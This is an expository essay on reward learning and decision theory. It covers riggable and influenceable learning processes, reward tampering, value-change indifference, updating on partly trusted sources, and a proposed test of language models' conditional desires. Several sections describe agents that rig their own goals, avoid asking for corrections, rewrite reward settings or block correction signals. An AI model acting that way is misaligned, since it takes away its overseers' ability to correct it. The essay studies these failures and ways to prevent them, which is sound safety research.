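Here μ is a possible world, P(μ|h) is the agent's credence in it after history h, and P(R|μ) is the probability that the reward function R is correct in that world. The agent's actions can help it learn which world it is in, but they do not affect which reward function is correct in that world.

A weaker condition concerns only averages. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value

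Σ_h P(h|π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, meaning every rule the agent could follow for choosing its actions. If some policy changes this expected value, the process is *riggable*.

The child's process can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child expects the parents to say. If the parents always agree and are equally likely to name either career, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

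The child's learning process is unriggable but influenceable if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is still influenceable because no fixed rule for which career is right in each world can match what the child would learn from both parents. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking would have to be certainly right to match the mother's answer, and medicine certainly right to match the father's.

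### What the definitions guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent that updates its credences by Bayes's rule cannot expect new evidence to shift them towards any particular world, because its possible later credences average to its present ones. If a fixed rule links worlds to reward functions, the same is true of its credences about reward functions.

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

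Armstrong had already proposed a stronger condition that rules this out. For any fact h, candidate u and action a,

E[P(C(u)|h, a)] = P(C(u)|h)

The condition is that the agent must not be able to change the expected probability that a set of values is correct, even if we assume some fact is true. The chess agent violates this condition because, if we assume the coin lands heads, reversing the goal lowers the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. Armstrong admits that he does not know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition in general, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

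Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. In the parents example, the new process needs some strange reward functions. In the world where both parents say "banker", the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

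The two processes also lead to the same behaviour, so the chess agent must have an uninfluenceable counterpart that takes the same action before the toss and then loses on purpose. The stronger definition is therefore limited, because an uninfluenceable agent can still behave badly if the fixed rule that links worlds to reward functions is a bad one.

Riggable processes can waste reward. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet under either career's reward function, asking the father would have been better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. Conversely, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of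 the learning, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example by training simple agents on a small grid. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the money if banking is the goal, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if medicine is the goal, and loses 0.1 every turn. An agent that asks neither parent continues to weight the two goals equally.

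They compared this standard learner with a counterfactual one, which pursues the goal it would have learnt by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
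| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner takes four extra turns to collect an answer it could already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking in order to keep giving half its weight to banking. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. The last row is the uninfluenceable case, in which the two learners behave alike.

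These agents are tiny and the researchers chose the rewards to bring out each fault, so the experiment does not show how often real systems would behave this way. It does show that trial-and-error learning on a badly defined goal can lead an agent to avoid a correction without any elaborate scheming.

### Removing the motive to interfere

The counterfactual learner is an instance of a general method. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now could write the message itself. If it is told instead to maximise what they would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message. Armstrong and colleagues show that the same change makes any learning process uninfluenceable, once the designers choose a default policy for the imagined case. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made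 under the default policy.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares this with direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the reward function its user intends and treats everything the user provides as evidence about it. In the paper's example, an agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct the error if the agent visits her, but the agent can also change the reward function's settings on its own. A standard agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits her as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds.

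This good behaviour rests on three assumptions. The user's data must affect the world only through what the agent does with it, it must reveal nothing about the world except the intended reward, and the reward function must not score the data itself. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative about what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues note that even this motive could be dangerous, because an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn her preferences faster.

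Direct learning also depends heavily on the agent's initial credences and on its likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each hypothesis about the intended reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this function from experience, and the designers must supply it. They commonly assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. This assumption does not hold for tampered data, and if it describes the user badly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual method needs no likelihood function, but the agent must predict how people would have behaved in a situation that never occurred.

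Both methods also assume that there is a settled fact about what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences change over time, perhaps because of the system. It calls their reward functions uninfluenceable only if they would develop the same way whatever the system did. An assistant that maximises satisfaction over many conversations may do well by making its users easier to please. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests asking users to rate each action separately. The system would then get no reward for changing their later preferences, although it might still change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes another approach, which is to learn a model of a person's preferences and then freeze it. The agent could no longer gain by changing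 the person, but it also could not learn from her later corrections.

Armstrong's value-change indifference takes a different approach. His agent fully pursues one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to pursue another, v. At that point its goal becomes

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + C

where u→v means that the signal gets through, u→u means that a random process blocks it for good, and C is a constant left over from earlier changes. The designers make blocking extremely unlikely. Suppose that the agent expects to score 50 on u if nothing changes and 80 on v if the signal gets through. The formula subtracts 80 and adds 50, so it expects a total of 50 either way. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the signal or by encouraging it.

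The method needs no theory of how feedback relates to true values, only a reliable way to recognise a legitimate signal. However, the resulting agent has no desire to learn. An agent that currently wants rocks would destroy every diamond within reach to gain one more rock, even if it knew that it would want diamonds tomorrow. Armstrong also acknowledges that the agent might not protect the machinery that updates its values, and might build other agents that lack it. Designers could add a preference for learning, but the agent would then no longer be indifferent. A direct learner has a reason to keep the diamonds, because it already accounts for the possibility that the user wants them.

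### Fixed desires in each possible world

Armstrong and colleagues liken uninfluenceable learning to Bayesian updating. It also closely resembles Bradley's account of fixed conditional desires, though this is an interpretation that neither he nor they state. The possible worlds form a partition. The rule P(R|μ) fixes which reward function is right in each world, and experience changes only the credences P(μ|h). For example, a child whose parents always agree wants to be a banker if they favour banking and a doctor if they favour medicine, both before and after asking them. These conditional desires are rigid in Bradley's terms, and asking changes only the child's credence about which career the parents favour.

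The riggable child, by contrast, is certain from the start which world it is in, so asking the mother changes its goal but none of its credences about the world. Value-change indifference also involves a change of desire, from u to v, and not just a change of belief. But its added constants resemble Bradley's k in that they cancel out when the agent compares its options after the change.

The comparison depends on how we divide the possibilities, as Bradley's theory always does. If the partition also records which parent the child asks, even the riggable child has fixed conditional desires: to be a banker if it asks the mother, and a doctor if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with any learning process behaves as if it were maximising one fixed reward function over complete histories, and that we cannot tell from that function whether the process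 is riggable. Fixed conditional desires therefore rule out manipulation only if the conditions are facts that the agent cannot arrange to suit itself, such as what its parents believed before it asked.

Preventing rigging is in tension with the original reason for learning values, which was to let people correct their mistakes as they went along. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, the designers have to settle in advance what counts as evidence about values, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. If they later find that they defined "asking" badly, the agent will interpret their objection under the same bad definition and may not count it as evidence.

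## Whether conditional desires can stay fixed when the source is in doubt

The file agent should delete the file once its credence that the owner wants this exceeds 2/3, but Bradley's rule does not determine how far a message from a doubtful source should move that credence. The message may also change what the agent thinks of the source, which is the greater threat to fixed conditional desires.

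### How far a doubtful report should move a belief

A report's likelihoods are the probabilities of receiving it under each hypothesis. Suppose the agent has a description of the source, according to which the message "delete" arrives with probability 0.8 if the owner wants the file deleted and 0.2 if she does not. If the agent starts at even odds and trusts the description completely, then after receiving "delete" its credence that she wants the file deleted is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

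Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe an agent that gives such a description only some probability of being right. It replaces each stated likelihood with a mixture:

t × stated likelihood + (1 − t) × alternative likelihood

Here t is the agent's trust in the description, and the alternative is the agent's own theory of how else the message could have come about. Suppose t is 0.6 and, under the alternative, "delete" arrives half the time whatever the owner wants. The mixed likelihoods are then 0.68 and 0.32, so the agent's credence rises to 0.68.

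The same message could be ten times rarer, with stated likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02, perhaps because the owner hardly ever writes to the agent about deleting files. An agent with complete trust would still end up at 0.8, because only the ratio of the likelihoods affects its update. For the agent with a trust of 0.6, the mixed likelihoods are 0.248 and 0.212, and its credence rises only to about 0.54. With a threshold of 2/3, this is the only case in which the agent keeps the file, though its credence of 0.68 after the more common message is only just above the threshold.

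The rare message has less effect because it is also evidence against the description. The agent expects it with probability 0.05 if the description is right and 0.5 if the alternative is, so receiving it lowers the agent's trust in the description from 0.6 to about 0.13. The more common message is equally likely either way, so trust stays at 0.6. Noor and Yang compare two text messages asking for money. If the text comes from a relative, we worry about the relative, but if it comes from an acquaintance who would almost never ask, we suspect a scam.

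Complete trust implies a condition that Noor and Yang call Homogeneity, which is that multiplying all of a report's likelihoods by the same positive number must not change the agent's preferences after receiving the report. They prove that an agent that satisfies their other axioms for Bayesian updating behaves as if it were updating on a mixture of the kind above, whether or not it satisfies Homogeneity. The main remaining axiom is that if the agent would prefer one option to another after the report under each of two descriptions of the source, it must also prefer that option when it doesn't know which description is right.

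The proof requires at least four possible states of the world. The file example has only two, so it illustrates the formula but not the theorem. Noor and Yang say that applications can ignore the four-state requirement.

The theorem lets an observer distinguish distrust from faulty reasoning. Noor and Yang survey several well-known rules for non-Bayesian updating and find that all of them satisfy Homogeneity but violate some other property. An agent that reacts differently to a report merely because the report is rarer may therefore be a sound Bayesian that doubts the report's source. Such doubts seem common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the description they received.

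Rare reports are sure to have less influence only if the alternative is uninformative, as it was here. If the agent instead suspects someone of reversing the owner's messages, the alternative likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8. The common "delete" message then raises its credence to 0.56, but the rare one lowers it to 0.28. If the agent suspects an impostor who would always write "delete", even the common message raises its credence only to 0.63, and it keeps the file. So besides a single number for trust, the agent needs a theory of what is producing the messages if the source is not what it seems.

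That theory may not stay the same from one message to the next. Noor and Yang's formula holds trust and the alternative fixed while the description of the source varies. They acknowledge that the description could be evidence about whoever supplied it, and trust would then change with each description. For example, a stranger who claims never to make mistakes may deserve less trust than one who admits to a few.

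### How distrust can reinforce a belief

Partial trust can produce a form of confirmation bias. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the owner wants the file deleted. The message is in fact "delete" with probability 0.8 if the owner wants the file deleted and 0.2 if not, and otherwise it is "keep". The agent again has a trust of 0.6, so it assigns a 60% chance to the message following these probabilities and a 40% chance to it being a coin toss. "Delete" raises its confidence to 95%, and "keep" lowers it to 81%. If its initial 90% was accurate, "delete" arrives 74% of the time, so its confidence averages 91.4% after one message. With complete trust, the average would be exactly 90%.

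The bias arises because the agent judges the source partly by whether it agrees with what the agent already believes. Trust rises to 0.69 after "delete" and falls to 0.44 after "keep". A second agent that started at 10% would average 8.6%, so the two would tend to move apart despite having the same source, trust and alternative theory. Noor and Yang prove that, as long as no message moves the agent in the wrong direction, this pattern occurs exactly when the described source is more accurate than the alternative under both hypotheses. The level of trust affects the size of the bias but not its direction. If the alternative is more accurate, confident agents drift towards the middle instead.

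However, this is a bias only because the agent's doubts are misplaced. If 40% of the messages really were coin tosses, the same agent's average credence would be exactly 90%. An observer who knows that the source is good will think the agent is stubborn, even though it may be responding correctly to a reasonable suspicion.

Noor and Yang's model does not easily explain the best-known experiment on the subject. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed the same mixed evidence on capital punishment to people with opposing views, and each side became more convinced. In the model, if everyone has the same alternative theory of how the source goes wrong, one message for a hypothesis and one against it move everyone in the same direction or move nobody. The model can reproduce the experiment's result only if people who start with different beliefs also have different theories.

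### Fixed and updated trust

If an agent eventually learns the truth, it can estimate a source's reliability by counting how often the source is right. We know how good pregnancy tests are because we can compare their results with later births. Often an agent has no such check and has to judge a source by how well its reports fit what the agent already believes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) studies Eric Olsson's model of such judgments. After each report, the agent uses its current trust in the source to revise its belief, and its current belief to revise its trust.

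These separate revisions can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is 95% confident of a claim, and one source then contradicts it three times. The agent's trust in the source, meaning the expected probability that the source is right, starts at 2/3. This is the mean of the agent's starting distribution, taken from von Sydow and colleagues, in which probability density is proportional to reliability.

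| Contrary reports so far | Belief with fixed trust | Belief with Olsson's updating | Trust with Olsson's updating | Belief if tracked jointly with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.67 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.52 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 86.4% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 91.9% | 0.37 | 82.6% |

After two reports, the agent that uses Olsson's rule considers the source more likely to be wrong than right, so the third contradiction makes it more confident in its original belief. The last column is for an agent that assigns a probability to each combination of hypothesis and reliability and updates them jointly. This agent also loses some trust in the source, but its belief keeps moving towards what the source says. The first agent goes wrong because it treats belief and trust as separate after the reports have linked them. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that agents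 of Olsson's kind are naive and that the rule is at best a heuristic.

They simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 rounds, with 100 runs for each setting. The hypothesis was always true. Agents occasionally received evidence of a given reliability, and once they were confident enough, they sometimes told their neighbours what they believed. Some networks used fixed trust and others used Olsson's rule. For comparison, isolated agents received the same evidence but could not communicate.

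Communicating agents that updated their trust approached the truth fastest at first. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, however, networks with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the updating networks had split into camps with opposite beliefs, and each camp treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view. When the evidence was more reliable, the updating networks stayed fast and the fixed-trust networks did not visibly overtake them. When the evidence was right only 33% of the time, agents of every kind moved towards the false belief.

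The comparison somewhat favours fixed trust, because those agents had a trust of 0.66, which was exactly right for the direct evidence in the case where they won. Von Sydow and colleagues also summarise earlier simulations of isolated agents, in which the two methods performed similarly. Updating was slightly worse when sources were fairly reliable, but better when agents started out knowing accurately how often the hypothesis is true. They argue that isolated agents with fixed trust would eventually beat all the others, since nothing stops them from converging on the truth if their evidence is better than chance. They did not simulate this, and they report that they did not fully agree among themselves on how to interpret the results.

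An agent may still need to revise its trust, because with fixed trust it cannot recognise an impostor. When it does, it should keep track of how its belief and its trust depend on each other. This requires dividing the possibilities more finely than "she wants the file deleted" and "she does not".

### When conditional beliefs change

Bradley's rule does not cover any experience that changes an agent's conditional attitudes. His examples include a drinker who learns about alcohol by drinking and someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. He excludes the non-rational effects of both experiences.

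The magpie example is harder to exclude, because Bradley had a good reason to change a conditional belief. Suppose he thought there was a 30% chance that the magpie had young and, if it did, a 20% chance that it would attack. He then hears from an expert that a magpie with young will attack. If he conditioned on the claim that either the magpie has no young or it will attack, his credence that it has young would fall from 30% to about 8%, although the expert told him nothing about whether magpies are breeding.

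Bradley instead recommends Adams conditioning, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams. The agent changes its credence in B given A, leaves its credence in A unchanged, and keeps its other credences given A-and-B, A-without-B and not-A. The chance of young stays at 30%, and the chance of both young and an attack rises from 6% to 30%. This reverses Jeffrey's rule, in which credences in the cells change and credences within them stay fixed.

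In Bradley's bus example, a change in a conditional belief gives a reason to change the probability of its condition, and vice versa. If you learn that the bus would probably make you late, you become less likely to take it. If you hear that someone else is going to take the bus, you may infer that he knows it is reliable, and so think him less likely to be late if he takes it than you did before.

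A defender of rigidity could reply that you should have considered this from the start. If the other man's taking the bus is a sign that he knows it is reliable, your old credence that he would be late, given that he takes it, should already have reflected that. This reply seems right for someone who has worked through the implications in advance, but it is less helpful to someone who first thinks about the man's knowledge on hearing his plans.

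Bradley (2005) concludes in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* that methods of conditioning are tools of judgement rather than valid rules of inference. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that Jeffrey's rule can violate a norm of minimising the inaccuracy of one's beliefs unless rigidity is assumed, and they derive a different rule for cases where it is not. Trpin (2019) argues in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that even when rigidity holds, Jeffrey's rule is not safe to use for some sequences of uncertain and non-misleading observations.

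### Invariance is a different claim

Philosophers also disagree about Invariance, the claim that learning that a proposition is true does not change how desirable that proposition is. Invariance is easy to mistake for rigidity, which is about how desirable other things are, given the proposition.

*Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (Stefánsson 2014) and *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) both argue that Invariance is false and inconsistent with Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, a certainty has no value as news, so as an agent becomes more confident of a proposition, its desirability must approach that of the logical truth T.

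In the file example, with the values used earlier, the news that the owner wants the file deleted is worth 5 to the agent at a credence of 0.5, 1 at a credence of 0.9 and nothing at certainty, which violates Invariance. But given that she wants it deleted, deleting is worth 20 more than keeping at either credence, as rigidity requires. So even if Stefánsson's argument succeeds, it is no objection to fixed conditional desires.

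The dispute began when David Lewis attacked the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes the thing to be good. Together with Invariance, the thesis implies that learning A should never change the agent's credence that A is good. Lewis showed that ordinary learning can break this independence. Suppose that "A is true" and "A is good" are independent and each has probability 1/2. The agent then learns that at least one of them is true. Its credence that A is good rises to 2/3, but its credence that A is good, given that A is true, stays at 1/2.

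Stefánsson and Bradley think Lewis should have blamed Invariance rather than the thesis about desire. Like him, they reject versions of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. But they find a rational agent's desires can match its expectations of goodness if there are many levels and the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. This would allow an agent's desires to follow its beliefs about what is good, which is close to what value-learning proposals require.

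Schwarz thinks the dispute over Invariance, like the one over how to measure conditional desirability, is only about where to put the zero on the scale. Suppose there are two equally likely possible worlds, worth +1 and −1, and the agent learns that it is in the second. If we keep the values of the worlds fixed, the desirability of being in the second world is still −1, and Invariance holds. If we move the zero so that what the agent now knows counts as neutral, that desirability becomes 0, and Invariance fails. We can choose either convention, much as we can choose to measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. As before, the choice doesn't affect which option the agent prefers.

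### Whether people's conditional beliefs stay fixed

Psychologists have tested whether people keep conditional probabilities fixed, as Jeffrey's rule assumes. Zhao and Osherson, in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, call this rigidity "invariance", but it is different from the claim that Lewis used. In their first experiment, participants estimated probabilities for Jeffrey's example of a cloth that looks green by candlelight, when the light is too poor to be certain of its colour. The second used one scenario in which keeping the conditional probabilities fixed seemed justified and another in which it did not. People's estimates roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle, and a repeat of the second experiment with 330 people recruited online gave similar results.

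The second scenario makes this more informative than a test of whether people's conditional beliefs ever change, because Jeffrey's principle does not require rigidity in every case. Someone who changed a conditional belief when given a reason to would not violate it.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Over (2014), in *Categorical induction from uncertain premises*, asked people to reason from statements such as "There is an 80% chance that falcons have an ulnar artery". Jeffrey's rule approximated the average judgement in some cases, but the pattern of answers suggested that people concentrate on the parts of the calculation with the highest overall probability instead of averaging over all of them. *Reasoning with uncertain categories* also suggests that people may not weigh all the possibilities when they make predictions about something whose category they don't know, even if they roughly do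 so when asked for each component separately.

These experiments concern beliefs, so they give only indirect evidence about desires. On Bradley's account, a change in conditional beliefs changes some conditional desires, but conditional desires can also change while conditional beliefs stay the same. The person who develops a disgust for wine, for example, might want different things but keep every conditional belief.

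### How doubt changes a conditional desire

In the file example, deleting the file was better by 20 if the owner wanted it deleted. That figure could hide an assumption about something else, such as whether a backup exists. Suppose she wants the file deleted now but may need it again next month. If there is a backup, deleting is better than keeping by 50. If there is none, deleting is worse by 10. At even odds of a backup, deleting leads by

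0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 20

Now suppose that doubts about a source cut the chance of a backup to 0.1. The lead becomes

0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4

Deleting the file is now worse than keeping it, even supposing the owner wants it deleted. The agent's conditional desire has reversed, so rigidity has failed, although the agent cares about the owner and her files as much as before.

A single message can have this effect. Suppose the agent's only reason to believe in a backup is an earlier message from the same account. If the account is genuine, the probability of a backup is five in six, and if it is not, there is no backup. The probability of a backup is then 0.5 if the agent's trust in the account is 0.6, and 0.1 if its trust is 0.12. Now suppose the account asks the agent to delete the file, and that an impostor would always send this request, while the real owner would send it with a probability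 of only 0.08 when she wants the file deleted. By Noor and Yang's formula, the agent's trust, assuming that the owner wants the file deleted, falls from 0.6 to 0.11. So a request to delete the file can remove the agent's reason for thinking that deletion is safe.

Adding the backup to the partition restores rigidity. If the owner wants the file kept, a backup should also matter, because it would make a wrongful deletion easier to reverse. Suppose in this case deleting is worse than keeping by 20 with a backup and by 60 without one, which averages to the original 40 at even odds. The table shows how much better deleting is than keeping.

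| | Backup | No backup | Average at even odds of a backup | Average if a backup has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it deleted | 50 | −10 | 20 | −4 |
| She wants it kept | −20 | −60 | −40 | −56 |

The first two columns give the agent's desires in the four cells of the new partition. These desires stay the same when the source comes into doubt, and only the probabilities change. An agent with the old, coarse partition would regard the averages in the last two columns as its conditional desires.

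The possibility of a backup also complicates the earlier test for changed goals, in which an observer checks whether the agent now switches choices at a different credence. If there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, the agent deletes the file once it is more than 2/3 confident that the owner wants it deleted. If the chance is only 10%, the agent never deletes the file, however confident it is. An observer who had not thought about backups would reasonably conclude that the agent had stopped caring what the owner wanted.

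An agent can also go wrong by keeping its desires fixed on too coarse a partition. Suppose it is 90% confident that the owner wants the file deleted, and doubts about the source have lowered its estimate of the chance of a backup to 10%. If it keeps its old figures of 20 and −40, which don't reflect what it has learnt about the backup, it calculates that deleting is better by 14 and deletes the file. On the finer figures, deleting is worse by 9.2.

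### What a finer partition costs

A full partition takes a lot of computation, even for an agent that knows every relevant factor. Each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cells, so ten factors make 1,024 cells and twenty make more than a million. Each cell needs a probability and a value for every option. The agent can save some work by ignoring factors that make little difference and by treating factors separately where they don't interact. But doubt about a source tends to link factors that the agent could otherwise treat separately. For example, if one account is the evidence for the owner's wishes, the existence of a backup and the backup's location, doubt about that account affects all three.

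Another approach is to give up rigidity for the original cells. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) argues that a non-rigid update is preferable when learning that something is true changes our views about how it is true. The paper generalises Bayes's rule to revise both the probability of a proposition and the probabilities of the different ways it could be true. For example, the owner might want the file deleted because she has a copy or because she has forgotten what is in it, and a message could make either explanation more likely. Such a rule is more flexible, but the agent still has to be able to distinguish the ways the proposition could be true.

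An agent that has never thought of backups cannot add them to its partition. It may notice only that a suspicious message has made deletion seem less attractive, even on the assumption that the owner wants it. Bradley observes that people often don't realise all that they have learnt, or fail to represent it adequately, and that only a failure of rigidity alerts them to this. An unexplained change in a conditional desire can therefore be a sign that the partition has left something out, and a system designed to prevent all such changes would lose that sign.

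But a system that accepted every such change would be easy to mislead. A hostile message might change what the agent wants for no good reason, and the agent could always attribute the change to some factor it had not identified. Some partition can make almost any change look orderly, so the agent needs independent evidence that the missing factor exists. In the file example, it could look for the backup. If it cannot find a candidate factor to check, it cannot tell from the change alone whether it has learnt something or merely been influenced.

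The agent could include a cell for "something important that I have not considered". Suppose deleting the file is better by 14 on everything the agent has listed, but worse by 100 in the extra cell. The agent should then keep the file if it gives the extra cell a probability above about 12%. This is a sensible way to make an agent more careful about irreversible actions, but the theory does not provide the 100 or the probability. The agent can also hardly have a settled desire about a cell whose contents it does not know.

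Even after the agent discovers the missing factor, its old desires do not determine its new ones. The figure of 20 could be an average of 50 with a backup and −10 without one, or of 30 and 10. If the chance of a backup is 10%, deleting is worse than keeping by 4 on the first pair of values and better by 12 on the second. The agent has no earlier conditional desire about backups to hold fixed, so it has to work out for the first time how much a backup matters.

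## Whether a new context changes what a model wants or what it believes

In the file example, we knew the agent's credences and desires from the start, but researchers who study a language model have only its outputs as evidence. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the task around a choice, models often chose differently, but that alone does not show whether the models wanted something different.

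### Three explanations of a context effect

When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death, but it never did so when asked the bare question. The essay prompt may have changed the model's beliefs about the outcomes. The model might interpret a self-modifying AI as a danger to a whole society in an essay, but as one program editing its own settings in a bare question.

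The prompt may instead have changed what the model thought the user expected. A model might infer that a teacher would prefer an essay about AI to one about a single death, and choose the option with more to write about. This is also a change of belief, because what the user wants is a fact about the world. But the belief is about the user, not the outcomes, so it should not affect the model's choice if the model thinks that choice will bring about one of the outcomes.

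Finally, the model's conditional desires may have changed. It might care less about a death whenever it writes essays, even if its beliefs about the outcomes and the user are the same.

Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing more and more of the situation in the prompt, then comparing the model's choices in two contexts.

| What the prompt fixes | If only beliefs about the outcomes differ | If only beliefs about the user differ | If conditional desires differ |
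|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Choices differ | Choices differ | Choices differ |
| What each outcome involves | Choices agree | Choices differ | Choices differ |
| What each outcome involves and what the user wants | Choices agree | Choices agree | Choices differ |

Trhlik and colleagues, whose experiments correspond to the first row, acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers about the user's expectations. They argue that their claims about context dependence hold whatever the cause. That is true of how a model chooses in the contexts they tested, but the cause matters for predicting what the model will do in a new context and for finding a remedy. Telling the model exactly what the user wants should help if it was guessing wrongly, but not if its desires have changed.

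### When every context counts as its own condition

Someone who believes that conditional desires stay fixed could accept all these results. Perhaps the model has always had one desire for when it is writing a school essay and another for when it is writing a vlog. Changing the task would then only change which condition holds. The obvious objection is that this defence could explain any set of choices.

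Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give the objection a precise form. Let a be an action, θ the state of the world and x the context in which the agent chooses. If utility can depend on all three, we can define

u(a, θ, x) = 1 if a is what the agent does in context x, and 0 otherwise

If utility could also depend on the context, every choice the agent makes could be described as maximising its utility, even if the agent had no beliefs about θ. Yamin and colleagues therefore let utility depend only on the action and the state.

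This restriction can make a change of desire look like a change of belief. Suppose a doctor orders kidney tests for patients with swollen ankles. She may believe that swelling is a sign of kidney disease, or she may just be keener to test people with swollen ankles. Her choices are the same either way, and Yamin and colleagues choose to treat any such pattern as belief. That is reasonable when the question is whether reported beliefs explain decisions, but it could mislead a test of whether desires stay fixed.

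Counting a context as a condition can be legitimate. Many people want blunt criticism from an editor but not from a friend, and we would not call their preferences unstable. Like Bradley's rule, this defence is empty only if researchers choose the conditions after seeing the choices. If they fix the partition beforehand and vary only the probabilities of its cells, the same few conditional desires must predict the choice at every credence. For the file agent, a single switching point of 2/3 predicts what it does at 40%, 60%, 70% and 95%, and any of those predictions could fail.

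### A test of fixed conditional desires

Researchers could run such a test on a language model using a version of the file example. They would first fix the partition, here "the owner wants the file deleted" and "the owner wants it kept". The prompt should settle any other relevant matter, such as whether a backup exists, so that later reports cannot change it.

They would then measure the model's preferences on each supposition, including how strong they are. One way is to compare both mistakes with the same kind of harm, such as a delay to the owner's other work. They could ask the model how long a delay would be as bad as leaving the file in place, supposing she wants it deleted, and how long a delay would be as bad as deleting it, supposing she wants it kept. If the answers are 20 and 40 minutes, the switching point is 2/3, as it was for the file agent. This assumes that a minute's delay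 matters equally in both cases.

Next, the researchers would give the model reports about the owner's wishes and measure its credence after each one. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a suitable procedure. It gives the model a prompt containing the evidence and the event in question, but no actions or payoffs. It asks for a probability five times, in a conversation separate from any decision, and averages the answers. The separation matters because models tend to give answers consistent with their earlier ones, as Gu, Wang and Han warn in *Alignment Revisited* (2025).

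Separate conversations create their own problem if the model reasons before it chooses, because its belief may change before the choice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. They let a model reason for a while, then branched the conversation and asked a separate question in each branch. Researchers could use the same method to ask for a credence in one branch and a decision in another, so that both follow the same reasoning and neither answer influences the other.

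The test itself compares the model's choice with the predicted one. Suppose that the model starts at even odds and that each source is equally accurate whatever the owner wants. The theory makes these predictions for a model that takes the stated reliabilities at face value:

| Reports that the owner wants the file deleted | Credence | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| One from a source that is right 95% of the time | 95% | Delete |
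| One from a source that is right 55% of the time | 55% | Keep |
| Four independent reports from sources that are each right 55% of the time | 69% | Delete |
| Four copies of one report from a source that is right 55% of the time | 55% | Keep |

The prediction should use the credence the researchers measured in the model, since a model may reasonably doubt a stated reliability. If its credence after the "95%" report is only 60%, we would expect a model with fixed desires to keep the file.

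Finally, the researchers would ask the two questions about delays again, with the reports still in view. If the answers are no longer 20 and 40 minutes, rigidity has failed on the chosen partition. They could then repeat the procedure within a school essay or a vlog. A context that changes only the model's beliefs about the owner should change its credences but not its answers to the two questions.

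### Whether decisions follow beliefs

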